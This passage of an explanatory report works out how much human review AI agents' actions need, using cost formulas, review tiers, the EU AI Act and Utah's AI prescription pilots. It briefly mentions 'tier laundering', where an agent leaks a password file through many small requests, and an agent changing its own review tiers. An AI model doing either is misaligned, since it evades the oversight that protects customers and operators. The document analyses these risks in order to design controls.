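The last two rows describe the same deletion with the same 30-day backup. R is what the shop actually gets back, which is nothing if nobody finds the mistake before the backup expires. With these numbers, skipping the review makes sense only if the shop has at least about a 95% chance of noticing a wrong deletion in time. An action that the shop can undo therefore needs an audit, meaning a later check by someone whose job is to look for mistakes. Otherwise a mistake can stand for years, as it did for innocent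 prisoners moved from death row to a life sentence.

The shop can also use the formula to decide whether to pay for a second reviewer. After the first reviewer approves an email, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 1 in 2,400. A second reviewer who catches 80% of those errors prevents $1.64 of expected loss per email, which barely covers her cost. If she sees the same screen as the first reviewer and catches only 40% of the errors he missed, she prevents $0.82 per email, and the shop should spend the money elsewhere.

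These results depend heavily on numbers that a company may not know. If only one email in 5,000 is wrong, review prevents $0.80 of loss and is no longer worthwhile. The shop can measure d and f by planting errors, but it has to find real mistakes to estimate p. It may also set L too low by counting only its own losses. A disclosed address could harm a customer hiding from a former partner far more than it would ever cost the shop.

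The catch rate may also fall as reviews increase. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, so each extra review may make the others less reliable. The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, so it overstates the value of review when there are many requests.

### The value of waiting

Waiting can also be valuable, as economists showed in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth if left alone. Because building is permanent and people who wait can still build later, someone who expects to learn more should not build now merely because the expected return is positive. Claude Henry similarly showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that people who replace uncertain values with their averages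 will choose irreversible options too often.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes to scrap a returned coffee machine that is 90% likely to be beyond repair. Scrapping a broken machine saves $20 in storage, and scrapping a working one wastes $100. A technician will test the machine tomorrow, and keeping it until then costs $3.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Scrap it now | 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $100 = $8 |
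| Wait for the test and scrap it only if it is broken | 0.9 × $20 − $3 = $15 |
| Scrap it now, if the recycling firm would return a working machine for $5 | 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $5 = $17.50 |

Scrapping the machine now has a positive expected value, but waiting is worth $7 more. If the recycling firm would return a working machine, acting at once is better, because the shop can still use the test result afterwards. A company can subtract the value of the expected information from c in the decision formula.

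The argument works only if information will arrive and someone will use it. Without the technician's test, the shop would pay $3 and learn nothing. Sometimes the only way to learn is to act, perhaps on a small scale. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as when a bank holds back a fraud alert. In death penalty cases, however, important evidence often kept emerging for decades, which is a reason to delay an execution even if every court has read the existing record carefully.

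### One hour of review for 10,000 actions

Now suppose the shop's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them irreversible, and the shop can spare one hour of a reviewer's time. Reviewing everything would give her 0.36 seconds per action, too little to read a name. If she reviews only the 20 irreversible actions, she has three minutes for each and can compare the original complaint with the record the agent opened.

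At an error rate of one in 500, about 15 of the irreversible actions each year would be mistakes. Reviewing everything would catch almost none of them. A reviewer who catches 80% would miss about three.

The same error rate produces about 20 wrong reversible actions every day, and under this plan nobody looks for them. The reviewer could spend two minutes on each irreversible action and use the remaining 20 minutes to check 40 of the others, chosen at random. She would find an ordinary mistake only about once every 16 days. But if a software update suddenly made 5% of the reversible actions go wrong, she would have about an 80% chance of finding one of them the same day. Random checks are good at revealing large new faults but poor at finding rare ones, so the shop also needs automatic comparisons and an easy way for customers to complain.

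The shop gains more from this plan if fewer of its actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's count of real tool calls, 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, the shop would have 80 irreversible actions a day, and the reviewer would have 45 seconds for each. That may be enough, since volunteers typically took 33 seconds with Hossain and colleagues' best approval screen. But if 22% of actions needed approval, as in the benchmark runs with Waghmare and Sufi's session guard, she would have only 1.6 seconds for each, and the sorting would have helped very little.

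### Five review tiers

A review tier is a class of actions that all receive the same kind and amount of review. The shop could use five.

| Tier | Actions it covers | Review | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log and sample | The shop can undo them exactly, and little is at stake | Software records everything and staff check a random sample | Edit a delivery address |
| Undo window | The shop can undo or cancel them for a limited time | A person or program checks before the time runs out | Delete old records that a backup keeps for 30 days |
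| One approval | Recovery is difficult, and the possible loss is moderate | One person approves, with the user's request and the log on screen | Refund $1,500 |
| Fresh review | Nobody can undo them, and the possible loss is serious | Someone decides the question again, using evidence the agent did not select | Email a customer's details to the courier |
| Prohibition | The possible loss is too large even with good review | Software blocks the agent | Send the whole customer database to an outside firm |

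In the undo-window tier, someone must be responsible for checking before the window closes. Otherwise a wrong deletion gets no more scrutiny than an address edit, although far more is at stake. The shop should also base the length of the window on how long people take to notice mistakes. A 30-day backup won't help if customers usually notice missing records when they file their taxes.

Fresh review takes more work than an ordinary approval, mainly because the reviewer needs separate evidence. For the courier email, she could read the original complaint and write down which customer it concerns before she sees the record that the agent opened. A program could compare the order numbers first and show her any mismatch. Her check has to include the step where the agent opened the record. If the shop can afford two people for this tier, the second should have evidence that the first lacks.

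Prohibiting an action makes sense when review leaves too much risk. The expected loss that remains after review is p × (1 − d) × (L − R). If leaking the whole database would cost $5 million, and the other numbers stay the same, each reviewed transfer still carries an expected loss of $2,000. Unless a transfer is worth more than that to the shop, the agent shouldn't be able to make one. The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own tiers, because one change could remove review from all its later actions.

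### What misclassification costs

If the shop puts the courier email in the lowest tier, it saves $1.60 of review per email but gives up $8 of protection. That is a net loss of $6.40 per email, or about $47,000 a year at 20 emails a day. The opposite mistake, sending a harmless action to fresh review, wastes only $1.60.

But the shop has 499 reversible actions for every irreversible one. If its sorting rules wrongly send 5% of the reversible actions to fresh review, the reviewer gets 519 actions a day and has seven seconds for each. She will miss most of the errors she would have caught in three minutes. To give her even one minute per action, the shop can wrongly send her no more than 0.4% of its reversible actions, or 40 a day.

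This makes it harder to follow Waghmare and Sufi's sensible rule that an unknown action should get the strictest class. The rule works if unknown actions are rare, so the shop should first classify the tools its agents use most. One label usually covers every use of a tool, so a wrong label on the email tool would leave all 20 emails unreviewed every day. An hour checking the labels on the most used tools by hand may therefore prevent more harm than an hour of approvals.

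### Tier schemes in use or proposed

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers of oversight for AI agents. Agents should take low-risk, reversible actions freely, tell an operator about medium-risk ones, and wait for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. An automatic filter first removes actions that break company policies. If a reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default, which for an irreversible action should be to do nothing.

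AWS also recommends showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning and past actions so she can decide quickly. It would be safer to show her the reasoning only after she has checked the facts.

In their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe several practices. They cite a Singapore government framework that gives four reasons to require approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and a limit that the user has set. Unusual behaviour is a helpful addition because sorting actions by type can't detect it. One address edit belongs in the lowest tier, but 400 in ten minutes deserve a person's attention. They also describe OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some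 high-risk tasks.

Ghanem (2026) gives the most detailed criteria in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which concerns AI systems that write, defend and test software. Five properties of an action determine how much freedom the system gets, and they closely match terms in the decision formula.

| Criterion | What it measures | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How severe the harm is if the action is wrong | L |
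| Reversibility | Whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it | R |
| Time-criticality | Whether a competent person has time to review it | c |
| Verifiability | Whether an independent check exists | d |
| Adversarial exposure | Whether an attacker can influence what the system reads | p |

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of the five criteria. The same action can get a different level of review depending on whether recovery works. A system may disconnect a live server by itself if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it, but otherwise a person must approve. For actions too urgent for approval, a named person decides in advance which ones the system may take and within what limits. The system can't take an urgent action outside those limits. The criteria don't include the harm from blocking good actions, so a company that followed them strictly could end up with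 too many approval requests.

Ghanem also argues that checking a sample of well-limited actions afterwards catches more errors than asking people to approve many beforehand. That is plausible given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers caught, but Ghanem doesn't test the two methods against each other.

### A four-tier scheme applied to 177 incidents

*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sorts actions by stakes and reversibility into four tiers. The agent acts freely in the first, notifies someone in the second, asks for approval in the third, and in the fourth either can't act or needs permission from several people. Customer refunds require approval by default. With the numbers used above, reviewing a $180 refund would cost the shop more than five times what it saves, even if the shop could never get the money back.

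Bahidika applied the tiers to 177 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI. Of these, 121 (68%) fell in the free-action tier, 9 in notification, 6 in approval and 41 (23%) in prohibition. Pairs of annotators agreed fairly well on the tier, with scores of 0.58 to 0.77 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

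These figures don't show that the scheme would have prevented harm. The incident records did not include reversibility, so Bahidika assigned tiers from how much harm had occurred and how independently the system had been acting. Every case of actual harm went into the prohibition tier because harm had occurred, but a company has to choose a tier before it knows how an action will turn out. Bahidika estimates that the scheme would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in 26 of the 41 cases, but this estimate assumes perfect enforcement and doesn't count the useful actions the scheme would have blocked. Bahidika also treats the other 15 cases inconsistently, prohibiting them in the scoring table but only requiring a notification in the later analysis.

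Those 15 cases involved systems with low autonomy, which Bahidika defines as a person approving each consequential action. If the incident records fit that definition, approval failed to prevent harm in all 15. Nobody knows how many harmful actions people stopped in the same period, so we can't calculate what share of them approval catches.

Bahidika also describes "tier laundering", in which harmless-looking steps add up to something serious, such as reading a file of passwords once and then sending the contents out in 25 small requests. Bahidika proposes, but hasn't tested, raising the tier when an agent's running totals pass a limit or its recent actions match a known pattern. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard works on a similar principle.

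### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law sets the amount of oversight mainly by what an AI system is for. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight of systems the law classes as high-risk to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people overseeing a system must be able to override or reverse its output and stop it safely. The article doesn't set a separate level of review for irreversible actions.

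Its most specific rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so either person can block the action. EU or national law can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although these are some of the settings where a false match can do the most damage.

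The rule sets how many people must check but doesn't require them to use different evidence. An explanatory passage of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. A second officer who checked where the person had been that day would probably add more than one who repeated the first officer's comparison of the blurred photograph with the passport picture.

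None of this applies yet, because an amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed the high-risk rules originally due in August 2026. Article 14 takes effect on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include biometric identification, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

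The shop's agent would probably fall outside Article 14 in any case. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common kinds of agent by the rules they trigger. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. One that answers customers and processes refunds usually only has to meet transparency and data protection rules, unless it also helps decide on matters such as credit or insurance. So an irreversible email from a customer service agent may need no human approval under the Act, while a recruitment agent needs oversight even for steps that are easy to undo. The paper also reports that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

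### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah is trying a system in which physicians review an AI's decisions less closely as it handles more patients. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

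The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm it could do before a physician looks at the case. The list excludes isotretinoin, a pill for severe acne that can cause birth defects. Review after the fact also makes sense because a patient can usually stop using a cream if a physician disagrees a few days later.

The state's contract with the company, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months from the launch. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes, so it has a financial reason to keep looking for errors after the approval stage ends. Everyone who signed the contract must agree in writing to any change to the safety protocol. The pilot is one of three that Utah added that month, according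 to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce loosens review only if physicians agree with the AI often enough. Physicians check the first 250 requests before renewal, and the AI must match their decisions on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after renewal, and the AI must match their decisions on more than 99%. After that, they check random samples each month. An AI that physicians would overrule 3% of the time in the long run would still have about a 13% chance of passing the first test, which allows at most four disagreements.

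Only one of the schemes described here, an older Utah pilot, appears to have published results from actual use. In that pilot, AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class beforehand and about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Utah's medical board worried that the AI would renew prescriptions without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

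Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Legion's system would fail its first test at that rate of agreement. But the sample was small, the physicians worked with Doctronic, and the agreement rate depends on how carefully they checked. The state has started an independent review, which would be more informative if some of the reviewing physicians made their own decision before seeing the AI's.

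Early success can't show much about rare errors. If physicians find no mistakes among the first 100 acne patients, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients the limit is about 0.6%. That may be good enough for skin creams, but according to the decision formula, the shop should keep reviewing its email to the courier until the error rate falls below about one in 2,500. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 7,500 emails in a row without a mistake, which would take just over a year at 20 a day. The reviewers would have to check each one well enough to notice any mistake, and the count would have to restart if the shop switched to a new model.
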